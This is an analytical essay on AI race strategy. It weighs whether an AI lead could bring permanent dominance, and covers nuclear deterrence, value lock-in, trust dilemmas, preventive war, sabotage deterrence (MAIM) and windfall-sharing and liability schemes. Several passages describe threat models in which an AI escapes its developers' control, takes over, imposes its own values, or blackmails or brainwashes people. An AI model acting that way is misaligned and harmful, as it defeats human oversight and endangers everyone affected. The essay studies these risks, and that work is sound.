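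So far, the public record looks more like steady progress from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 on Epoch AI's index in September 2024, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 nineteen months later. That is more than twice the rate of improvement for models that do not reason before answering, but the rate has been steady. However, a point near the top of the index may represent more real progress than a point lower down, and an acceleration that began in the summer of 2026 would not appear in scores from the spring. In September, Amodei gave AI's contribution to its own development as a reason to slow down. thezvi likewise remarks of China's shorter lag that "the months are denser now".

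In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see AI improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and AI research includes both. A system can easily test whether a change makes training faster, but it is harder to tell whether a research question is worth months of computing time. If people still have to make those choices, the time between generations of AI systems will not keep getting shorter.

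Rivals could also close a gap by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a five-level security scale, on which a company at level five could keep out the best-resourced states. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and doubt that a few months' work could take them to level four. A thief would still need the skill and computing power to use the stolen model. If new generations came every few weeks, the thief would also have to keep stealing, and the leader might by then have AI guarding its networks. Theft therefore seems likely to prevent a lead that builds over years, but less certain to prevent one that opens in a few months.

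### Can a lead overcome nuclear weapons?

A large lead in AI gives a developer dominance only if its system can defeat whatever its rival has. Advocates of racing often imagine a threshold beyond which the leader can dominate everyone with a weaker system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive strategic advantage might instead require a gap of many levels, such as a leader at level 30 and a rival at level 15. In that case, a lab that always stayed one generation ahead would never gain a decisive advantage.

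The strongest reason to doubt military dominance is nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it, because it could destroy cities without first winning a battle. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear-armed state conquer another. To do that, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

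A disarming strike has to succeed against every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store. If there are 100 targets and each attack has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing cities. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, so it would have little basis for trusting its estimate of the chance of success.

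The rival can also make the task harder. Fearon mentions decoys, command systems disconnected from outside networks, and missile submarines in lakes such as Baikal, where no enemy ship could follow. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a smuggled bomb or a nuclear-powered torpedo of the kind Russia is developing.

These arguments have two weak points. First, the calculation treats the attacks as independent, but one breakthrough might disable many weapons at once, for example by taking over the system that sends launch orders. Fearon thinks isolation and paper code tables could protect that system, but he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Second, he relies on the rival to respond in time, but a government might need years to protect its forces, and an AI lead might grow dangerous in months. Even so, a leader would have to be extraordinarily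 confident to attack, and states such as China and Russia already have large forces designed to survive a first strike. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and have this protection only if an ally provides it.

A new weapon also has to get from design to use. AI might work out an excellent way to use drone swarms, but an army would still need factories, supplies and training, and people with conflicting interests would have to make thousands of decisions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. Kapoor and colleagues similarly expect the pace of AI's effects on society at large to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

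MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where research needs expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. But they expect explosive industrial growth to follow the growth in research. If robots could build factories and more robots, a shortage of skilled labour would no longer limit production, although mines, power stations and machine tools would still take time to build. That build time is probably the most important unknown in the argument for dominance, because a rival could use it to catch up.

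The prospect of dominance might provoke an attack. A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the leading state's data centres while it still can. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House essays, emphasises that national leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, fear of one could start a war. An attack might end the leading state's advantage, but it would hardly be a safe or reliable way for the other side to avoid domination.

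### Dominance without conquest

A country that leads in AI might come to dominate the others through economic growth, without invading anyone. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output, and AI makes its economy grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After ten years it has 77% of world output, and after 20 years it has 97%. If the others copy the technology after two years and then grow just as quickly, the leader's share stops rising at 35%. Dominating this way therefore depends on keeping the technology from others for a decade or more, far longer than any lead measured so far.

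A nuclear-armed country could still refuse to obey such a leader, as North Korea refuses to obey the United States. The country would keep its laws and territory, but might have very little say over anything beyond them, including who used the resources of space. That would be a serious loss to a government that cares about the distant future, but a government that mainly wants to protect its own people would mind it much less than being conquered.

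Nuclear weapons also don't protect a government from its own officials or companies. Fearon cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who warn that the head of an AI project, a president or a group of officers might seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Past coups have needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. A sufficiently capable and loyal AI workforce would reduce that dependence. Such a coup is the most plausible way for a company to gain political dominance, since it has no army or territory of its own. But taking over one country, even a powerful one, would leave the other nuclear states in place.

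### How a regime might last

Human regimes change because rulers die, successors have different aims, officials disobey and subjects rebel. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove each of these causes. They think institutions run by AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely.

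Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Digital information makes this possible because a copy can be identical to its original. If each copy of one binary digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, the institution could compare its copies annually and restore whatever the majority contain. With three copies, the chance that the majority are wrong is about 0.03% a year. With 11, it is about 0.04% over a million years. The same principle applies to a complicated goal, which would contain billions of digits and need more copies or a more efficient error-correcting code. Keeping the copies far apart would protect them from local disasters.

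Later readers can disagree about what a text means even if its exact words survive, as judges do about constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind that understands the values, either an AI system or a detailed digital emulation of a human brain. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask it. Each copy would begin in the same state, so centuries of experience would not change its views.

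The institution would then need workers to carry out those judgements. AI systems could do every job that officials, engineers and police do now. Other AI systems could supervise them by testing them in simulated situations before giving them power, regularly restoring them to an earlier state and having several of them check one another's work. Automated soldiers and surveillance would add the protection against revolt that Aschenbrenner described.

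*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats value lock-in as one of the major challenges that rapid progress would bring. It could happen through binding commitments, for example if two powers jointly built AI systems to enforce a treaty and gave those systems enough control that neither power could later withdraw. This would not require a single winner, and the treaty might protect both sides' freedom. But it would also bind generations who had no part in the agreement, and nobody could correct bad terms.

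The institution would still face outside threats, but Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and have given it the means to defend itself. A country that has won a race but still faces nuclear-armed opponents does not meet that condition. Their report is therefore much stronger support for the claim that dominance could become permanent than for the claim that being first would bring dominance.

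Some people who take lock-in seriously have been cautious about the evidence for it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own series of essays and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* argues the case much more carefully, but still about machines that nobody has built.

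### What could break it

Very small risks add up over very long periods. An institution with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving for 10,000. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average risk of about one in ten million a year. Redundant copies can make random errors that rare, but they don't protect against a mistake that all the copies share, such as a flaw in the original goal or a weakness in the design of every automated guard. Resetting the system to an earlier state would also restore the flaw.

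A ruler must also stay in power until AI can do every essential job, and until then depends on engineers, soldiers and officials who may object to what they are building. If the winner is a democracy, its voters will disagree about which values to make permanent, or whether to make any permanent. These obstacles make deliberate lock-in less likely, but they would do little to stop a small group that already controls capable and loyal AI.

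The most serious objection is that the winner might lose control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a human group has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls the AI systems behind that advantage, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. The faster one generation of AI produces the next, the less time people have to test each one. So the speed that would turn a six-month lead into dominance would also make it less likely that people held that dominance.

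An AI that escaped control might use the methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe to fix the future, but not according to its developer's values. The same objection applies if people lose control gradually, as governments and companies hand decisions to AI systems until people can no longer reverse them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that dangers such as misuse do not end with the first AGI, so even a winner that keeps control at first could lose it later.

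### How the doubts multiply

The chance of lock-in by the winner is the chance of a lasting lead, multiplied by the chance that such a lead gives dominance, multiplied by the chance that dominance becomes permanent. The next table gives three sets of invented estimates. The last column also factors in a 50% chance that the winner keeps control of its AI, which is treated as certain in the other columns.

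| | Lasting lead | Dominance | Permanence | All three | All three, and the winner keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Strong faith in nuclear deterrence | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Confident believer | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% | 20% |

Even the confident believer should consider lock-in by the winner less likely than not. The measured gaps are a reason for a lower figure in the first column unless AI research accelerates sharply, and deterrence is a reason for a low figure in the second. If a leader did achieve worldwide dominance and kept control of its AI, it would be easier to believe that its dominance would be permanent.

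Multiplying the estimates is only correct if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress explodes, and each of the three steps has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Someone who considered the steps separately would give each a 50% chance and arrive at 12.5%. The true figure is about 36%, because an explosion makes all three steps likely together. But if an explosion also leaves the winner only a 50% chance of keeping control, the figure falls to about 18%.

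The lab's choice between testing and releasing showed that even a small chance of lock-in can dominate a decision when the actor compares it only with ordinary losses. The result changes when the actor compares it with another total loss. Suppose racing raises an actor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the actor thinks a rival's permanent rule would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe that killed everyone. If the winner has a 12.5% chance of achieving lock-in, racing makes a rival's permanent rule 2.5 percentage points less likely. The actor therefore gains only if racing adds less than 2.5 points to the overall chance of catastrophe. With the 1.3% estimate in the table, that limit falls to about a quarter of a point.

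## If the winner does take all, is racing the wise choice?

Suppose the first state to build superintelligence could permanently dominate all the others. Winning would then be worth a great deal, but rivals could work this out too, and a system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. Whether racing is wise depends mostly on what rivals would do if the state held back, and advocates of racing often assume an answer without giving evidence.

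### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that advocates of a race make, and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This would require the owner's military power to grow too quickly for other states to keep up, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

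Such a government would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. The first is that its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the state would have little reason to hurry. The second is that the state keeps its project secret, but a project of this size would show up in energy use, supply chains and construction. The third is that its rivals think they can still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

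A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI system. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that the state is more likely to lose control if progress is fast enough to bring a decisive advantage, though Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely. Losing control would also do more harm than it would with a weaker system, because the escaped system could overpower every army on Earth.

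Even a state that kept control of the system would face a danger at home, since the few people directing it could use it to seize power. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States. This argument matters less to a dictator, who doesn't mind concentrated power, though a dictator might fear that the head of the project would seize power.

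Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that would race anyway. In their example, the United States is close to building a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. The United States therefore builds, because it prefers a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% risk of Chinese dominance.

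That calculation leaves out war and the danger at home. If each of those also has a 10% chance, and the United States considers them equally bad, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 27% and holding back becomes the better choice. But if the chance of China building superintelligence were 50%, racing would be better again. The choice therefore depends on how likely China is to build it, and that likelihood presumably rises if China sees the United States doing so.

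### A trust dilemma, with conditions

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. A simple model shows when they are right. Suppose that if both states pause, the world stays as it is, which counts as 0. Winning safely counts as 1 and a catastrophe as −9, and p is the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. If the rival pauses, building is worth

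(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p.

A state should therefore match its rival's pause if p is above 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk would be enough.

The payoff for losing doesn't appear in this condition because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. Fear of defeat alone therefore can't create a prisoner's dilemma in this model; at least one side must want to win for its own sake. This result depends on what happens after a pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one of the two states still goes on to win after both pause, so each has a reason to get ahead even if its rival pauses. An agreement would remove that reason if it prevented anyone from finishing, but not if it only slowed the race.

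Fear of defeat does make trust harder to achieve. The next table shows how confident a state needs to be in its rival's restraint before it should hold back too, if p is 20% and two racing states are equally likely to win.

| How bad losing is | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as winning is good) | 44% |
| −4 | 67% |
| −9 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 80% |

Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect monitoring is enough, because the more a state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back. With their illustrative payoffs, it needs only 11% confidence. But those payoffs make holding back alone only slightly worse than a mutual race. A state that believes in lock-in would consider holding back alone far worse, and would need much more confidence.

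Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, where only the order of the numbers matters, and adjust them three times.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
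| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a trust dilemma. Someone who believes the winner takes all would reject the third row and keep 4 as the payoff for racing alone. The game would still be a trust dilemma as long as cooperation raised the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, so for a believer the argument depends on that last adjustment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have changed more in the second row. Many of the dangers they describe also arise when only one side races, and if those dangers lowered the payoff for racing alone below 3, the game would be a trust dilemma without the changes in the later rows.

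They list five such dangers: takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that together bring down society, and a gradual handover of power to machines. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 23%. Solving the technical problem of giving AI the right goals would remove only the first danger. On the same assumption, a state that won the race with an obedient AI would still face a 19% chance of at least one of the other four.

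### Why a state that expects to lose might attack

War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason states sometimes fail to reach it is the commitment problem. A state that will be much stronger tomorrow can't make a binding promise today not to use its strength. Robert Powell later showed that a large and rapid shift of power can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts.

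A race for superintelligence fits this theory closely. Suppose everything two countries could ever enjoy is worth 100, with 10 available before superintelligence and 90 after. If the country that is behind fights now, each side has an even chance of winning everything but loses 20 in the fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 30 to each, and both would prefer to split the 100 peacefully. But once the leader has superintelligence, nobody can make it hand over its rival's half. The most the leader can reliably offer is the 10 available now, which is less than the 30 the rival expects from fighting, so the rival fights.

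If the leader could guarantee its rival more than 20 of the later 90, peace would be better for both. The rival would also accept the 10 if the threat of nuclear retaliation raised the losses from war from 20 to 45, because fighting would then be worth only 5.

The rival could attack without starting a full war, for example by hacking a training run, bribing an engineer, or bombing a data centre. Suppose such an attack would halve its chance of permanent defeat but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war. If the rival is 90% sure it will lose, the attack makes sense as long as permanent defeat is at least 22% as bad as nuclear war. If it sees only a 10% chance of losing, defeat would have to be at least twice as bad as nuclear war for the attack to make sense. A country is therefore much less likely to attack if it still hopes to win.

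Stealing the leader's work is safer for a rival than using force. Katzke and Futerman point out that if spies can steal that work, the race may not produce a lead, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force. Better security at a leading lab therefore protects its lead but may also increase the risk of war.

People who consider such a crisis seem to reason this way. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise about China reaching AGI before an American firm. The more weight participants gave to the advantage of being first, the more seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, urged American agencies to study whether they could stop China from reaching AGI first, including by military strikes on data centres. The United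 States was ahead at the time, so even a country in the lead may consider attacking if it fears a surprise from its rival.

There are also good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not stop a large AI programme, and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think war would become more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, and the United States has risked nuclear war before, over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

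Karl Mueller, in the essays by Kreps and colleagues, adds that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy it, expecting to use it better. With that plan, China would want American research to continue so that it could steal the results. Mueller also advises a leader with a nervous rival not to exaggerate AGI's military power. According to the theory of commitment problems, American speeches about permanent supremacy give Beijing reason to think it has nothing to gain by waiting.

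### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for sole control of superintelligence, with methods ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They argue that if every state knew this, none would make such a bid, and the threat of attack would be stabilising. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Under their wider plan, the United States would also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and stay competitive.

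MAIM works only if each side can see when the other is getting too close, can stop it, and can do so without starting a larger war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts all three. He sees no obvious point at which a state should strike, and doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of targets involved without using nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could block the attack.

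Mazarr also thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, as the other would still have enough weapons to retaliate. Under MAIM, striking first is how the system is supposed to work. An error could therefore start the attack that the threat was meant to prevent. If there is a 2% chance each month that one side wrongly concludes the other has gone too far, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years is 70%. At 0.2% a month, it is 11%.

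Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less dismissive. They think sabotage could delay the largest projects and give researchers time to make AI safer. But it wouldn't stop progress in chips and algorithms, so a dangerous system would eventually need less equipment and be easier to hide. If developers also got better at keeping out hackers and spies, missiles might be the only way left to threaten a project. They leave open whether MAIM is worth trying, since an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear war too.

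MAIM does answer one argument for racing, because a state that can reliably stop its rival doesn't need to outrun it. But that state needs good intelligence on the rival's progress and an effective way to sabotage it. With both, it could also monitor a treaty and enforce it by threatening sabotage.

### If the rival will race anyway

The simplest reply to all this is that the rival will race regardless, so holding back only hands it the victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race. A state that considers permanent defeat as bad as extinction should probably race, even at considerable risk. A state that considers defeat half as bad as extinction, and expects its rival to win safely, should race only if racing has less than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. That threshold is lower if racing might also end in defeat.

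They do deny that a state could be certain. In 2025 they argued that no real AGI race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models. A year later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But this is evidence of China's policy while superintelligence seems distant, and Beijing might change that policy if it saw a breakthrough.

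It also matters whether the rival can advance by itself. A fast follower of the kind Mueller describes depends on the leader for part of its progress. Suppose China is seven months behind and the American programme stops. China would need about 14 months to catch up if half its progress had come from copying American systems, and seven if none had. An American government that says China will race regardless should therefore be able to say how fast China would advance with nothing new to copy.

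### If nobody can check an agreement

Even if two states both want to stop racing, they may be unable to prove that they have stopped. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the essays by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors with enough access to detect cheating would also see military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones.

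Katzke and Futerman apply earlier work by the same two scholars to superintelligence and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that no economy depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. They concede that such a project could become harder to detect if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or needed far fewer chips. A more immediate difficulty is that companies use the same kind of data centre to build ordinary commercial models, so inspectors would have to know what the machines were doing as well as where they were.

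Miles Brundage, another contributor to the essays, suggests accounting for how a country uses nearly all of its computing power. Suppose a country has 10 million advanced chips, inspectors can account for 95% of them, and a secret project would need 1 million chips for a year. The 500,000 unexplained chips would take two years to do the work, which might be long enough for someone to notice. But if better algorithms cut the computation required to a third, the same chips would need only eight months. As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to keep reducing the number of unexplained chips to get the same amount of warning.

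The case for racing is therefore strong if the rival has a large hidden stock of chips or efficient methods that nobody else knows about, and much weaker if its chips come from a few factories and most of them are in large, visible buildings. Monitoring can also be useful without being perfect. In the simple model above, a state that valued defeat at −4 or higher needed to be only 67% confident that its rival would not race.

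### If a lead would buy time

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both value a lead because the leader could use it to work on safety. The argument appeals to people who fear both a rival's victory and a catastrophe, but it leaves out the research time lost during the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

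Suppose that at an ordinary pace, developers would reach dangerous systems in 24 months. By racing, the leader gets there in 12 months, six months ahead of its rival, then pauses for those six months to work on safety. That gives it 18 months for safety research instead of 24. But researchers may learn more from nearly dangerous systems than from weaker ones, and the systems may be able to help. If each month counts three times as much in the last quarter of development and during the pause, both routes provide the equivalent of 36 months of early research. Racing is then better for safety only if late research is worth more than three times as much as early research, or if the lead is longer than six months.

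This comparison assumes that the rival would also have kept to the ordinary pace. If it would have raced anyway, a six-month lead is clearly better than none. But the lead helps only if the leader uses it to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that much safety research consists of tests that warn when a system is dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

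The rival can also shorten the pause. If it doubles its speed, it can make up seven months of progress in three and a half months. If it steals the leader's system during the pause, it can catch up almost at once, and a system that stays the same for months is easier to steal than one that keeps changing. A rival that expects to lose for good also has its strongest reason to attack while the leader is pausing to be careful.

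The lead therefore gives the leader more time only if the rival is well behind, can't steal or quickly rebuild the leader's system, and doesn't feel threatened enough to use force. A believer in winner-take-all lock-in can't easily count on the last condition, because a rival with the same belief has good reason to feel threatened. The leader must also be more careful than the rival, and each side is likely to think it is the more careful one.

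Sarah Kreps argues for speed on different grounds. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when neither side knows what the other has and each may misjudge the danger. A faster and more open race, she argues, would shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. If racing cut the uncertain period from four years to two but tripled the risk in each year, the total risk would rise by about half. Kreps's argument also depends on a rival being open about its progress, but fierce competition gives each side a reason for secrecy.

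### Labs have a government above them

A lab has better grounds than a state for saying its rivals will race anyway. Its competitors are already building the same thing, and if it stops alone, they can hire its staff and take its customers. But a lab is subject to a government that could slow all its domestic competitors at once. In Gan's model of three labs, a shared rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, which no lab could achieve alone. No world government exists to impose such a rule on the United States and China, so they have to rely on agreements, monitoring and threats.

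A lab can therefore race while its rivals do and also ask its government to restrain every lab, including itself, without contradiction. If it opposes such rules, it can no longer say that only its competitors prevent it from slowing down. It could still object that domestic rules would let foreign labs win, but that objection depends on the argument about a rival state and requires the same evidence about what that state would do.

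A lab's victory would also be less complete than a state's. The lab's government could take over its data centres, regulate its products or seize its most powerful system. The lab would have to overpower or capture that government to win permanent control for itself. An executive who fears that a competitor in the same country will rule the world should consider whether the government could prevent it. In most cases, strengthening the government would be easier than winning the race.

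A lab also can't manage the military risks it creates, because it has no nuclear deterrent and can't negotiate with China. If its progress frightened China into an attack, much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision to race. This is a reason for governments to decide how fast the leading labs should go.

### Neither racing nor stopping

A state that can neither trust its rival nor accept the dangers of a race could instead prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, however it comes about. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of AI. They draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of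 the Cold War.

The strategy weakens the motive to race by making second place less dangerous. In the earlier example of a lab choosing between testing and releasing, early release was the better choice once the chance of lock-in passed about 12%. A state with the same payoffs would race if it put that chance at 20%, but would do better to be careful if stronger defences cut it to 10%. Strong defences also give a rival less reason to attack, because the attack is less likely to work.

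Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds continued investment to avoid falling far behind and a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI programme. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that neither side ever gets a sudden, general advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as central parts of a competitive strategy. This approach may be more acceptable to a government that still wants to win.

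The Rideout strategy would not protect the loser if the first superintelligence could overcome any defence. It is therefore most useful to a government that thinks lock-in is possible but not certain, or that expects the winner's advantage to grow slowly enough for others to respond. It also does little to address loss of control, because it does not change the pace of development.

Resilience has drawbacks as well. Mueller notes that a state has to pay for most defensive measures in advance, and that private companies may resist them because they reduce efficiency. Some measures could also hinder an agreement. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect it from attack, but inspectors would be looking for hidden data centres. Spare capacity, stronger cyber defences and better methods of tracing an attack to its source avoid this problem, because they protect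 a country without concealing what it is building.

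## What could make coming second less costly?

Governments can slow a race by limiting how fast developers go or by making victory worth less. A speed limit doesn't narrow the gap between winning and losing, so a developer that secretly breaks the limit still gains the full benefit of coming first. In Gan's model of three labs, a common rule on speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% but leaves every lab tempted to cheat. If the labs instead split the whole prize equally and each chose its own speed, the chance of catastrophe in the same model would be 12%. This is close to the result of the common rule, but it depends on the labs believing that the winner will share the prize.

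### Pledging the windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI fairly. A company that signs it promises to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues asked whether the clause would also make developers more careful, and added two quantities to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

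The first, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The other is donation enmity, which measures how bad a team considers the donations, relative to disaster. At 0.3, a team thinks that seeing the whole prize go to the chosen causes is 30% as bad as a disaster. If we write d for donation enmity, a safe winner now gets 1 − τd, and a loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). Dividing both payoffs by the winner's changes nobody's choices and gives the original game with a lower enmity:

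effective enmity = e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

The next table applies this to two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1, e = 1 and d = 0.3.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Probability of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 47% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 13% | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

Both teams do best by pledging everything, because two races in three would otherwise end in disaster. They would agree to a full pledge as long as donation enmity was below 0.83. In a less dangerous race, with e = 0.5 and μ = 2, the limit is about 0.42. Bova and colleagues find throughout the model that a team gains more from the clause when the race is more dangerous. A team might still prefer to stay out while the others sign, so the researchers suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor joins.

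Teams can also sign after they learn who is ahead. If the leader's advantage is 0.4 and enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4. With d = 0.3, a pledge of 68% is enough to let it take full precautions. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and the runner-up's rises from 0 to 0.48. But a leader whose advantage already allows full safety gains nothing by signing and loses whatever it gives away. The clause is therefore easiest to agree on before anyone is far ahead.

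A profit-sharing clause does little to reassure people who fear a rival's power. In the earlier example of a lab choosing between testing and releasing, coming second meant a loss of 0.9 under lock-in, and the lab tested first only if that loss was below 0.15. If lost profits make up 0.2 of the 0.9, sharing all of them still leaves a loss of 0.7, and the lab releases early. Bova and colleagues allow the prize to include economic power, provided the winner can divide it, but political authority over the long-run future is much harder to divide than money.

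Paying the losers could also attract more competitors. With no information and μ = 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to zero when there are two teams. If the payment draws in a third team, the risk rises to 33%, and with five teams it is 60%. Donating to good causes avoids this problem, since a newcomer gains nothing extra by taking part.

In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri model the race as a contest in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. They conclude that a prize for a useful result short of AGI makes it more likely that someone will find the dominant system, so they think it makes public control more urgent. Because such a prize rewards progress, a policy meant to calm a race should instead compensate the losers, which reduces the penalty for being slow.

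### A guaranteed share and a deposit

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers giving the follower a direct share of AGI's value. If deploying costs 10 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe, two states that expect the winner to take everything rush to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5. Guaranteeing the follower a quarter of the value doubles that threshold to 25, and an equal split removes any reason to be first.

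The paper also works out how large the share should be. If a catastrophe would cost each state 100, deployment benefits the two together only when AGI is worth more than 62.5. To make the states wait until then, the follower's share has to be

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40% with these numbers. A worse catastrophe raises the required share towards one half but never beyond it.

Under an equal split, the state that deploys still bears the cost of 10 alone, so each state would rather let the other go first, even with a system that would benefit both. The paper accepts some extra delay as a margin for error, because the world can still get postponed benefits later but cannot recover from ruin.

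Liability instead makes winning recklessly less attractive and leaves the loser as badly off as before. Under the paper's proposal, a developer deposits money with an independent custodian before it deploys. In the formula, it loses the deposit if its AGI proves unsafe. With a winner-take-all prize, the deposit must equal twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, here 200, to raise the threshold to 62.5. The loss is doubled because the deployer would otherwise ignore its rival's loss.

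The paper recommends liability mainly for disasters that people would survive, because nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits still help. A deposit of 50 doubles the threshold from 12.5 to 25, and adding a 25% share for the follower raises it to 50.

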